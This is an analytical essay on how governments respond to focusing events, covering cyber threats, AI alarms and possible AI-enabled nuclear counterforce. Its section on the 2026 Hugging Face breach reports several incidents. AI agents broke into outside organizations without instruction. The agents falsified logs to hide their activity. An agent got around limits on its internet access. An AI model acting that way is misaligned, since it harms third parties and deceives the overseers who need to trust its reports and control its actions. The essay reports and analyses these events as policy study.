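American officials spent decades predicting an attack that would make the country take hacking seriously. Winn Schwartau, a technology writer, was using the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" by 1991. Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* traces the phrase back only to June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch warned of attacks on vital information systems, but it searched only one news database. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a skeptical 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that the predicted nationwide blackouts and looted treasuries were still hypothetical.

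The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (October 2012), a speech to business leaders. He imagined attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid, perhaps alongside a physical attack. He said the result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would kill people and "paralyze and shock the nation". The real attacks he cited were milder, having slowed the websites of some large banks and, in the case of one virus, ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

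Panetta wanted Congress to act before such an attack. He backed a cybersecurity bill and called for protecting companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats, and for basic security standards for power plants, water plants and gas pipelines. Five weeks later, despite the defense secretary's warning, the bill failed in the Senate for the second time that year. President Obama issued an executive order in February 2013, but its standards were voluntary. Congress did not pass a law on information sharing until December 2015.

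*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the use of its title phrase from 1991 to 2016. The meaning hardly changed in that time, and the phrase nearly always referred to a physical catastrophe after an attack on critical infrastructure. Government officials did the most to spread the warnings, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated them uncritically.

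In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole and published Democratic Party emails during the presidential election, an operation that caused no physical destruction. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that worrying about a cyber doomsday had made threats of this kind harder to see. They quote James Lewis, a security expert, who compared the focus on infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French forts that the German army went around in 1940. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly argues that such warnings create fear and distract from more practical work.

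The argument is plausible but hard to prove. C4ISRNET also notes that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress months before the Russian operations that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least one senior official was not focused on that scenario. The Obama administration also knew about the Russian operation before the election and hesitated partly because it feared looking partisan. Since 2019, hackers have caused the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline and hidden in American water and power networks, which makes Panetta's scenario look less far-fetched.

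The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" may have done more harm by setting the bar too high. A Cato Institute article argues that two large thefts of government data came nowhere near the death and destruction the phrase implies, and that nobody would miss the significance of a real cyber Pearl Harbor. An official waiting for an attack like that can dismiss every lesser intrusion.

### Five intrusions

The table shows five of the most serious intrusions in the United States. The last column measures time from the day the public learned of each one. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two groups of Chinese hackers.

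| Intrusion and date of disclosure | Time hidden | Harm | Main federal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), June 2015 | About a year | Hackers tied to China copied records on about 22 million people | Law on sharing information about cyberattacks | 6 months |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | About 9 months | Russian spies entered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Sanctions on Russia, then an order on software security | 4 and 5 months |
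| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | About a week | Criminals forced a shutdown that caused fuel shortages | First mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines | 3 weeks |
| Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | At least 4 years in some networks | No disruption, but access to power, water, transport and communications | FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers | 7 months |
| Salt Typhoon, autumn 2024 | A year or more | Spies collected call records and some conversations | Sanctions and a ruling on telephone companies' security | Under 4 months |

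Visible disruption brought the fastest response. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, drivers across the Southeast lined up for gasoline. Pipeline security guidelines had been voluntary for years. Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration required companies to report incidents, and it ordered stronger protections in July.

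Covert intrusions also prompted action, though more slowly. President Biden's staff spent months drafting his broad order on software security because of SolarWinds, in which Russian spies had hidden malicious code in a routine software update. He signed it on May 12, 2021, five days after the pipeline shut down, which made it look like a response to the shortages, but the pipeline attack at most sped it up. Versions of the law that followed the OPM theft had been before Congress for several years. That law mostly concerned companies, although the thieves had robbed a government agency with outdated security. In both cases officials used an event to adopt measures they had already prepared, as they did after September 11.

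Other differences also help explain the speed of the response in 2021. The government had the legal power to order pipeline companies to improve their security. Espionage is harder to respond to because the United States does it too. Clapper said of the OPM theft that one almost had to salute the Chinese for it. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of visible harm from the effect of having an easy remedy.

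Volt Typhoon is the closest parallel to a counterforce buildup. American agencies concluded that its hackers wanted to be able to disrupt essential services in a war or crisis, rather than to steal secrets. Their access grew over years and did no harm in peacetime. The government issued detailed warnings and cleaned the routers, but it did not impose anything like the pipeline rules on water companies. In October 2023, five months after Microsoft exposed the group, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement that states check the cybersecurity of their water systems, because several states and industry groups had sued. In response to Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it reversed the ruling under new leadership in November.

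### DeepSeek and Claude Mythos

The first AI release that governments widely treated as a shock came from a Chinese company, DeepSeek. On January 20, 2025, it published R1, a model that reasoned about as well as the best one OpenAI then sold, and anyone could download it for free. A week later, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, fell 17 percent. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Trump called the release a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

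Much of the news was already a month old. In December DeepSeek had released an earlier model, V3, and reported that its final training run cost less than $6 million. Specialists noticed, but markets did not react until R1 and a popular phone app brought the news to wider attention.

DeepSeek drew attention to competition with China and, to a lesser extent, to the safety of users' data. Several governments banned the app from official devices. Even if DeepSeek was a Sputnik moment, its effect on chip policy was brief. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then lifted the restriction in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip.

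In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in widely used programs that the company gave it only to selected organizations at first, to let them fix their systems. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger.

Mythos was also part of a trend. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had estimated that the length of the tasks they can complete was doubling every few months. The announcement made that trend news. The worry was that criminals or foreign spies might soon use a similar model to attack banks and other companies. The same skill could in principle help a state break into a rival's military networks, but bank executives had no reason to raise this.

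### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

In July 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into a company without being told to. Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an account METR published in August. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that they falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

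This was close to a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it was sudden and rare, harmed an identifiable victim, and showed that much worse could happen. Unlike the two earlier episodes, it drew attention to the danger that companies might lose control of their own systems.

Companies responded before governments did. On August 18, five weeks after the breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, and it also suspended some of its riskier training and testing. After another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access on September 20, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models could use tools. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a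 week later that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

On September 29, eleven weeks after the breach, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord can't be enforced in court, but it was still a change for Trump, who had dismissed the need for guardrails earlier that month. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies, which officials confirmed on September 30, looked like another response to the breach, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI admitted its part.

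More incidents came to light in the meantime, including one in which Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Repeated incidents might wear people out, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* offers some evidence that public attention can fade. It compares a year of Google searches about each of three groups of six hurricanes, from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper attributes this to political polarization and a flood of information and misinformation, which it argues have made events and the stories people tell about them less powerful.

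That is weak evidence about repeated AI alarms. Storms differ in strength and in where they land, people may have started looking for news elsewhere, and searches don't measure government decisions. The study also examines the aftermath of one enormous crisis, not a series of similar ones. In the summer of 2026, the reaction grew with repetition, since OpenAI's September pause was much broader than its August one. This fits O'Donovan's tentative finding that the effects of events can accumulate, although evidence from a few months at a few companies cannot rule out fatigue later.

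### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Neither leader promised to slow down. Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

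Officials probably had the recent breaches in mind. The news site Arab48 reported that before the summit, Bessent had named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-government groups among the risks under discussion. Arab48 also reported that the White House had not specified which incidents would count, which agencies would run the channel or how it would work.

Whether the channel is useful will depend on those details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former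 White House official, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results.

Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation against security risks and for human control of AI, so the two governments may not mean the same thing. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

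These official statements deal with hackers, AI agents that escape control, and machines that might start a war, but they do not mention the survivability of nuclear forces. A country could keep humans in charge of every launch decision and still use AI to find its rival's submarines. Melanie Sisson, another Brookings expert, came closest to the subject when she told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. She was describing an emergency, not a slow change in how many weapons would survive an attack. Either government may have raised survivability in private.

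### Whether a warning shot slows a race

In writing on AI, a warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would probably change nothing and might make matters worse, though many people hope one would persuade governments and companies to cooperate.

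Tan models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans do. The leader is the player that deploys first, and the follower is the other one. Their payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI, S is the share of that value the follower gets, and π is the probability that the system is safe. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I is the leader's investment. A player should deploy first if leading pays more than following. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value of V at which this happens:

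V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

D drops out because a catastrophe would ruin both players whichever of them caused it, so fear of a catastrophe gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Deployment can therefore begin while its expected value is still negative. Tan calls the range of values where this can happen the "suicide region".

Suppose I is 10, the follower gets nothing and a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces both players that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 instead of 100. The table shows how large the prize V has to be in each case.

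| Condition | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pays more than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leading has a positive expected value | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Leading pays more than following, if the player thinks a rival's system is only 75 percent safe | 6.25 | 0 |

In the first row, the warning changes nothing. In the second row, the suicide region grows because deployment now has a negative expected value for any prize between 12.5 and 62.5. In the last row, the warning speeds up the race. A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's wants to deploy first to keep the rival from deploying badly, and wants this more as the stakes rise.

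The result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other deploys. If both could wait, neither would face the catastrophe, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of being first, but argues that the study describes the period before a race has begun. He also treats a warning shot only as information about how bad a catastrophe would be. An incident may instead show that AI systems are less safe than people thought, as the Hugging Face incident mainly did. If both players cut their estimate of safety from 80 to 40 percent, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile doubles from 12.5 to 25, because the leader is less likely to collect it.

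Events in 2026 fit the model in part. OpenAI's pauses seem to contradict it, but the breach also had consequences for OpenAI alone, such as investigations and lost trust. Tan's remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system face consequences itself, so he would expect a pause under that sort of pressure. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

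The evidence fits the saviour effect in the last row less well. Tan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as someone who races because he trusts his own company's safety work more than his rivals'. But in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its speed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Public statements are weak evidence, and both companies kept competing, but neither argued that the breach was a reason to go faster.

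Between governments, the race continued much as Tan would predict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Bessent had promised cooperation on shared risks while the two countries compete for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Still, the assumption that the winner takes everything looks too strong so far, since DeepSeek gained a great deal as a follower. If the follower could expect even a quarter of the prize, the threshold for leading in the example would double to 25.

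Tan thinks a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change the payoffs, either by making companies deposit money they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains. Governments would need to have such plans ready beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists open research questions about emergency planning, including how governments could learn the right lessons from an AI emergency.

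A counterforce buildup has different payoffs from Tan's race to AGI because the ruin is not shared in the same way. In Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back keeps the peace, so a first strike has to be worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, where π is now the probability of destroying the opponent's weapons before they can be used. With I at 10 and D, the cost of retaliation, at 1,000, the gain would have to exceed 1,020 if the strike had a 50 percent chance of success, 122 at 90 percent and only 20 at 99 percent. Better counterforce erodes deterrence by raising that probability, but the threatened country has a strong incentive to lower it by hiding or protecting its weapons, and can do so without its rival's cooperation. A warning shot could therefore be more effective against a counterforce buildup than in the race to AGI, if it revealed the threat to nuclear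 forces. The alarms of 2025 and 2026 were instead about Chinese competition, software flaws and runaway agents.

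## How visible an AI-driven counterforce buildup would be

Some writers fear that a country with much better AI could become able to disarm a nuclear rival before the rival had done anything about it. That fear depends on four premises:

1. The buildup would come in small steps.
2. Outsiders would not see it.
3. Governments need an event before they respond.
4. Their response would take longer than the buildup.

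A government that reacts only to events would never respond to a buildup that was both gradual and hidden. If it learned of the buildup in some other way, it would begin to respond, but might finish too late.

Past cases are evidence against the premise that governments need a focusing event before they respond to a threat. Eisenhower gave the ICBM top priority two years before Sputnik, and Russia was designing weapons to get around American missile defenses while those defenses were still tiny. The other premises depend heavily on whether the buildup consists of new hardware or better software.

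### Two kinds of buildup

Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a hardware buildup in the mid-2030s. By then, in his scenario, AI does most office work and programming, and either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The leading country uses AI to design military equipment and to manage the projects that build it. It launches large constellations of satellites that use radar and lasers to search for submarines and mobile launchers, and its underwater drones follow the submarines. To stop the missiles that survive a first strike, it builds thousands of interceptors on the ground and puts about 100,000 more into orbit. Pimpale estimates that the buildup would take two to five years once the lead was large enough. He doesn't specify how large that is, so it is hard to say when the buildup would begin.

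The plan depends on AI making military equipment far cheaper. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that 7,800 orbiting interceptors would cost about $720 billion. At that rate, 100,000 would cost more than $9 trillion. Pimpale (2026) suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cut costs to a tenth, which would reduce the total to about $900 billion.

Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by between half and about two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require eliminating most of the cost of manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain only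 a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But he concedes that much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is unwritten and may be hard to automate, so his estimate of two to five years looks optimistic.

A software buildup would use equipment a country already has. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Better software could go through all of it, combine faint clues from different sensors, and narrow down where a mobile launcher might be. AI could also help hackers get into the networks that carry launch orders.

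The two kinds overlap. Pimpale expects most of the improvement in finding submarines to come from software. A country could launch radar satellites to track tanks and later use new software to search the same data for missile launchers. A modest change could make existing equipment much more dangerous, as with the W76-1 fuze.

### Doubts about whether it would work

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same time, without being able to rehearse against the real targets. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To attack, the president would have to stake the country on a program that nobody had tested in a war.

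Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still get its location to a weapon and the weapon to the launcher, which may have moved by then. He also doubts that drones and sensors could make submarines easy to find throughout the oceans, because an attacker would need so many of them and would have to keep them powered and in communication.

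Software by itself cannot shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike, so an attacker facing a large arsenal would also need interceptors, which are the hardest part of the buildup to hide. Outsiders are least likely to see a buildup that relies on software alone, but it is also the least likely to disarm Russia or the United States. A country with only a few launchers and submarines has more reason to worry about it.

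A partial advantage may still be worth having. As Winter-Levy explained, many scholars think it hardly matters whether a first strike destroys 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American policymakers have long seen losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way has a reason to keep improving its software even if it never expects to find every missile.

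### Whether the steps would be small

A software buildup would probably come in small steps, with each update helping the attacker find a few more launchers than before. Small improvements can matter a great deal to an attacker who has to find every launcher. Suppose a country hides 20 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding each one.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 20 |
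|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising the chance of finding each launcher from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the chance of finding them all, though it might look like a routine upgrade. This calculation assumes that each launcher is found or missed independently, but a cover or decoy that fooled the software once would probably fool it again. The attacker could not be sure where it stood in the table, and the defender would know even less.

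Hardware would also be deployed gradually. If one rocket could carry 50 interceptors, putting 100,000 into orbit would take 2,000 launches, or almost two a day for three years. No single launch would change much, but other countries track launches and would see the total rise.

A faster buildup is less gradual, and even a government that compares each year only with the last will react to a large enough jump. If a rival finishes its buildup in three years, about a third of the whole threat arrives each year. The first and fourth premises therefore work against each other, at least for things that the government can count. A fast-rising number of satellites could draw attention as rising COVID-19 case counts did.

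*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an internet forum, describes how a country with a large lead could avoid a sudden event. It would make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear retaliation, until its rival had given up most of its independence. The plan is weak because, as the post acknowledges, nobody can reliably predict which demand would provoke retaliation.

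### What a rival could see

The table lists the main parts of both kinds of buildup. The last column applies Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

| Component | What a rival could observe | When | Could it become a focusing event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Launches and orbits, but not the main purpose, since armies also use them to follow vehicles | From the first launch, or earlier in public budgets | Only if someone explains the danger publicly |
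| Laser satellites that search the sea | Launches and orbits, and a fairly clear purpose | From the first launch | Possibly |
| Military functions hidden on commercial satellites | Very little, unless a spy or insider reveals them | Perhaps years after launch | Yes, if a government or newspaper exposes them |
| Underwater drones | Trials, and drones that a navy catches following its submarines | During trials or first use | Yes, if a government displays a captured drone |
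| Interceptors | Construction, tests, launches and very large budgets | Years before the system is complete | Yes, most likely at the first deployment in orbit |
| Image analysis, sensor fusion and targeting software | Contracts and job advertisements, but not how well the software works | Perhaps never | Only through a leak, a spy or a boast |
| Cyber access to command networks | Traces that the intruders leave | When the defender finds them | Yes, but the defender may keep it secret |
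| The AI models behind all this | Data centers, purchases of chips and commercial releases | Early | Yes, though people may see only an economic or cyber threat |
| Final preparations for a strike | Unusual movements of submarines and bombers | Months to hours before | Yes, but very late |

A rival could count radar satellites accurately without knowing whether the software on the ground could tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. In the 1970s the United States could at least watch Soviet missile tests, and it still badly misjudged the missiles' accuracy.

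In his essay for the Modern War Institute, defense analyst Iskander Rehman doubts that either side could tell when its rival had developed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. He also doubts that either could tell whether an AI system had begun to improve itself. Experts often assume that governments will know when a rival is close to developing superintelligence, but Rehman expects recognition to come slowly, partly because such a system might not resemble human intelligence. Governments may not even know what companies in their own countries have developed. The companies can be slow to find out too, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face breach.

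Rehman cites the surprise over DeepSeek as evidence that a rival's progress is hard to judge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the news had been public for a month before the markets reacted. His argument also concerns the moment when a country gets a much better AI system. A rival that missed that moment would have other chances to notice a hardware buildup, which would take years of construction, but might have no other chance to notice a software buildup.

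Winter-Levy makes the same distinction. If the United States filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defense, other countries would see the changes and have time to respond. But those countries might not notice if the United States became much better at interpreting intelligence it already collects.

Secrecy also limits what the attacker can gain. Pimpale compares a covert buildup that ends in a surprise attack with an open one, in which the stronger country shows its rival that resistance is hopeless and wins without fighting. An open buildup gives the rival time to prepare. A covert one requires a government to hide a vast project for years, which he doubts is possible, and then to start a nuclear war. A country that built its forces secretly would have to reveal them to win concessions. The announcement would be a focusing event, but it might come too late for the rival to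 respond.

### Fear as a reason to act early

Governments might respond before they had seen much. Pimpale expects the projects to affect policy long before anyone completes them. Countries that merely believed AI might weaken their deterrent would have reason to build more weapons, leave less time for decisions, threaten one another's satellites and target the companies that make AI and its chips.

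China's reaction to THAAD, a missile-defense system the United States deployed in South Korea against North Korean missiles, is a small example. According to Pimpale, China objected fiercely because the system might help the United States tell real Chinese warheads from decoys in a nuclear war. China was protesting a possible use of equipment that was there for a good reason. But it could see the equipment, and protesting takes far fewer resources than building a new missile force.

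Horowitz argues that the risks governments take with AI will depend largely on how confident they are in their second-strike capability. A government that feels safe has little reason to automate early warning, but one that thinks its submarines are vulnerable may do so, or may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. A frightened government can therefore respond quickly in ways that make accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy gives the example of launchers that drive faster to keep an enemy from finding them and crash more often as a result.

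Fear may also come at the wrong time. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little even as it improves. He writes mainly about how armed forces see their own systems, but the same thing could happen when they judge a rival's. A government might buy expensive countermeasures before AI could find its launchers, then lose interest just as the danger became real. Similarly, the alarm over American silos in the late 1970s came about ten years before the Soviet missiles that would have justified it.

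Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. Rehman points out that when neither side can measure the balance, both may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but neither can be confident that a first strike would work. He also expects AI to help the side hiding its weapons, for example by inserting false images into an enemy's satellite data or by making drones sound like missile submarines. An attacker might then see many targets and be unable to tell which were real.

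On balance, the third premise looks false for the hardware buildup. China and Russia have both responded to smaller and less threatening American systems. The premise is harder to reject for software, because an official who asks for billions of dollars to protect submarines needs evidence to show the people who control the budget. General anxiety about AI might be enough to persuade them, but it could just as easily lead them to fund a faster AI program instead of submarine protection.

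### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries could threaten sabotage to keep one another from gaining a dangerous lead in AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, its rivals would interfere with its AI projects, starting with cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalating to attacks on data centers. Each country would expect this and hold back. This works only if rivals can detect such an attempt while they can still stop it.

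Rival governments could probably see a lot of each other's AI progress, because large data centers are easy to find and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. AI companies are also bad at keeping secrets. Pimpale notes that competitors soon copied the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in its o1 model, and that researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. He argues that the gap in AI capability between two rival countries matters more than the absolute level of either. A country could roughly estimate that gap by comparing its rival's public models with its own.

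But rivals need to know what a country's AI can do, and its data centers show only how much computing power it has. Rehman doubts that rivals could find out in time. Timing matters because trained models need little computing power to run, so destroying data centers mainly stops a country from training new ones. A government that waits for clear proof will probably act too late, while one that acts on early signs could start a war over a harmless project. Sabotage can also make spying harder. Pimpale points out that spies who sabotage a company's systems risk losing the access that let them steal its secrets. The same access could have told them how far ahead the company was.

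He thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leading country by some months but would not stop it permanently. That seems a fair estimate, given rivals' limited visibility. They can probably see enough of a large AI program to slow it down, but too little to choose the right moment for a decisive attack.

The scheme is also poorly suited to countering a software buildup against nuclear forces. It targets the largest AI projects, but an intelligence agency could improve its image analysis with already-trained models. By the time a rival learned of this, the only targets left to sabotage might be ordinary computers in a government building.

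### An illustrative timeline

The fourth premise compares two lengths of time, and a made-up case shows how they interact. Suppose a country needs three years to build the means to destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The rival notices after two years and needs five more to complete a countermeasure, including the time it takes to agree on one. The countermeasure is ready in year seven, so the rival is vulnerable for four years. In general:

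years vulnerable = years until the rival notices + years for the countermeasure − years for the buildup

The table varies one number at a time. The buildup times cover Pimpale's range of two to five years. The countermeasure times run from six months, for covering roads and building decoy launchers, to seven years, the upper end of his estimate for building new submarines even with AI's help.

| Case | Buildup takes | Rival notices after | Countermeasure takes | Years vulnerable |
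|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 4 |
| Faster buildup | 2 years | 2 years | 5 years | 5 |
| Slower buildup | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years | 2 |
| Rival notices immediately | 3 years | 0 years | 5 years | 2 |
| Rival notices on completion | 3 years | 3 years | 5 years | 5 |
| Decoys and covered roads | 3 years | 2 years | 6 months | 0 (ready 6 months early) |
| New submarines | 3 years | 2 years | 7 years | 6 |

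A one-year change in any of the three numbers changes the period of danger by the same amount, but the time a countermeasure takes has the widest realistic range. Across that range, the period of danger runs from zero to six years, compared with two to five years for either of the other two numbers. Even a rival that noticed the buildup on the first day would be vulnerable for two years if its only countermeasure took five. To avoid this, it would have had to start the countermeasure two years before the buildup began.

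If nobody notices a buildup, the rival never starts a countermeasure, so it makes no difference whether one would take six months or seven years. For hidden software, whether the rival government notices matters most, unless it has already taken precautions for other reasons.

Political delay can cancel the advantage of a quick remedy. If officials in the decoy case argued for two years before ordering any, the decoys would arrive a year and a half after the buildup was complete. Two years is not a pessimistic assumption, given that the MX missile went on alert seventeen years after the first official warning about American silos.

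The formula also treats a country as either safe or unsafe. But within days, a threatened country can make itself harder to attack by sending its launchers out of their garrisons and more of its submarines to sea. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind because so many weapons are then in known places. A higher alert would protect the country for part of the dangerous period, but it is expensive to keep up for years and makes accidents more likely.

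Pimpale expects the country with better AI to find a way around each countermeasure faster than its rival can think of the next. If netting hid launchers from radar, for example, the attacker could add other kinds of satellite, and the defender might end up building the sort of costly fixed shelters that the United States rejected for the MX. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that deterrents only gain time. It predicts that China will use that time well because it has its own AI industry, and that Russia will fall behind. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more hopeful about the weaker side, because a government does not need advanced AI to put nets over roads or build dummy trucks, and the attacker has to be almost certain it has seen through all of them.

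## What could take the place of a focusing event

Cheap countermeasures do not help a government that never notices a rival's new software. The rival might reveal the capability, as the US Navy did in 1985 with its plans to attack Soviet submarines, or outsiders might discover it, as researchers discovered China's missile silos. But rivals reveal capabilities only when it suits them, and satellites cannot photograph software. A government could instead arrange in advance to review a slow trend and decide how to respond. The table lists six ways that governments or companies have tried to do this.

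| Device | Example | What prompts a decision | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing self-testing | SSBN Security Program, since about 1970 | A test finds a weakness | The Navy |
| Staged demonstration | Eligible Receiver, 1997 | A friendly team breaks in | Senior defense officials |
| Legal trigger | Nunn-McCurdy Act, 1982 | Costs pass a fixed percentage | The Pentagon, then Congress |
| Preset capability threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level, 2026 | An AI model reaches a defined ability | The company's executives |
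| Expert commission | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | A report | The president and Congress |
| Composite index | RYAN, 1980s | A score falls below a set level | The Soviet leadership |

### Hunting one's own submarines

In the late 1960s a Pentagon task force tried to work out how safe the Navy's 41 missile submarines were. According to McHugh, a Navy captain who later managed the program that followed, the task force gave up because it knew too little about the threat and the physics of finding submarines. In October 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, proposed a separate budget line for the problem. He cited the growing size and improving technology of the Soviet submarine force and mentioned no incident, so this was a response to a gradual threat. The Navy set up the SSBN Security Program, which looks for ways an enemy could find American nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines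 (SSBNs).

Foster wanted the program to use people who did not also hunt Soviet submarines. The technology was similar, but he feared that anyone doing both jobs would favor one at the expense of the other. The Navy chose the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, partly because it had never done research on hunting submarines, according to Ravnus, an analyst who helped found the program.

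*APL's Submarine Security Program*, by Holmboe and Seymour, describes how the program's staff investigate a possible weakness. They start with an effect a submarine has on its surroundings, such as making noise, leaving a wake or disturbing the earth's magnetic field. They list the unknowns about the effect, study it in the laboratory and at sea, and estimate whether an enemy could use it. If so, they develop a countermeasure or change how crews operate. If not, they write up the result and stop, though they may return to it when technology improves. An investigation of a promising detection method is complete only after a full-scale test at sea, and some have taken more than ten years.

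The staff ask what the laws of physics allow, so they do not have to wait for evidence that a rival has built a particular sensor. This approach also protects them against false alarms. Rear Admiral Robert Wertheim, who oversaw the program in the 1970s, said that "in the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat." The staff found, for example, that the underwater waves a submarine creates leave no detectable heat trace at the surface. They also measured how easily radar could spot a floating antenna wire, and the Navy changed how crews used it.

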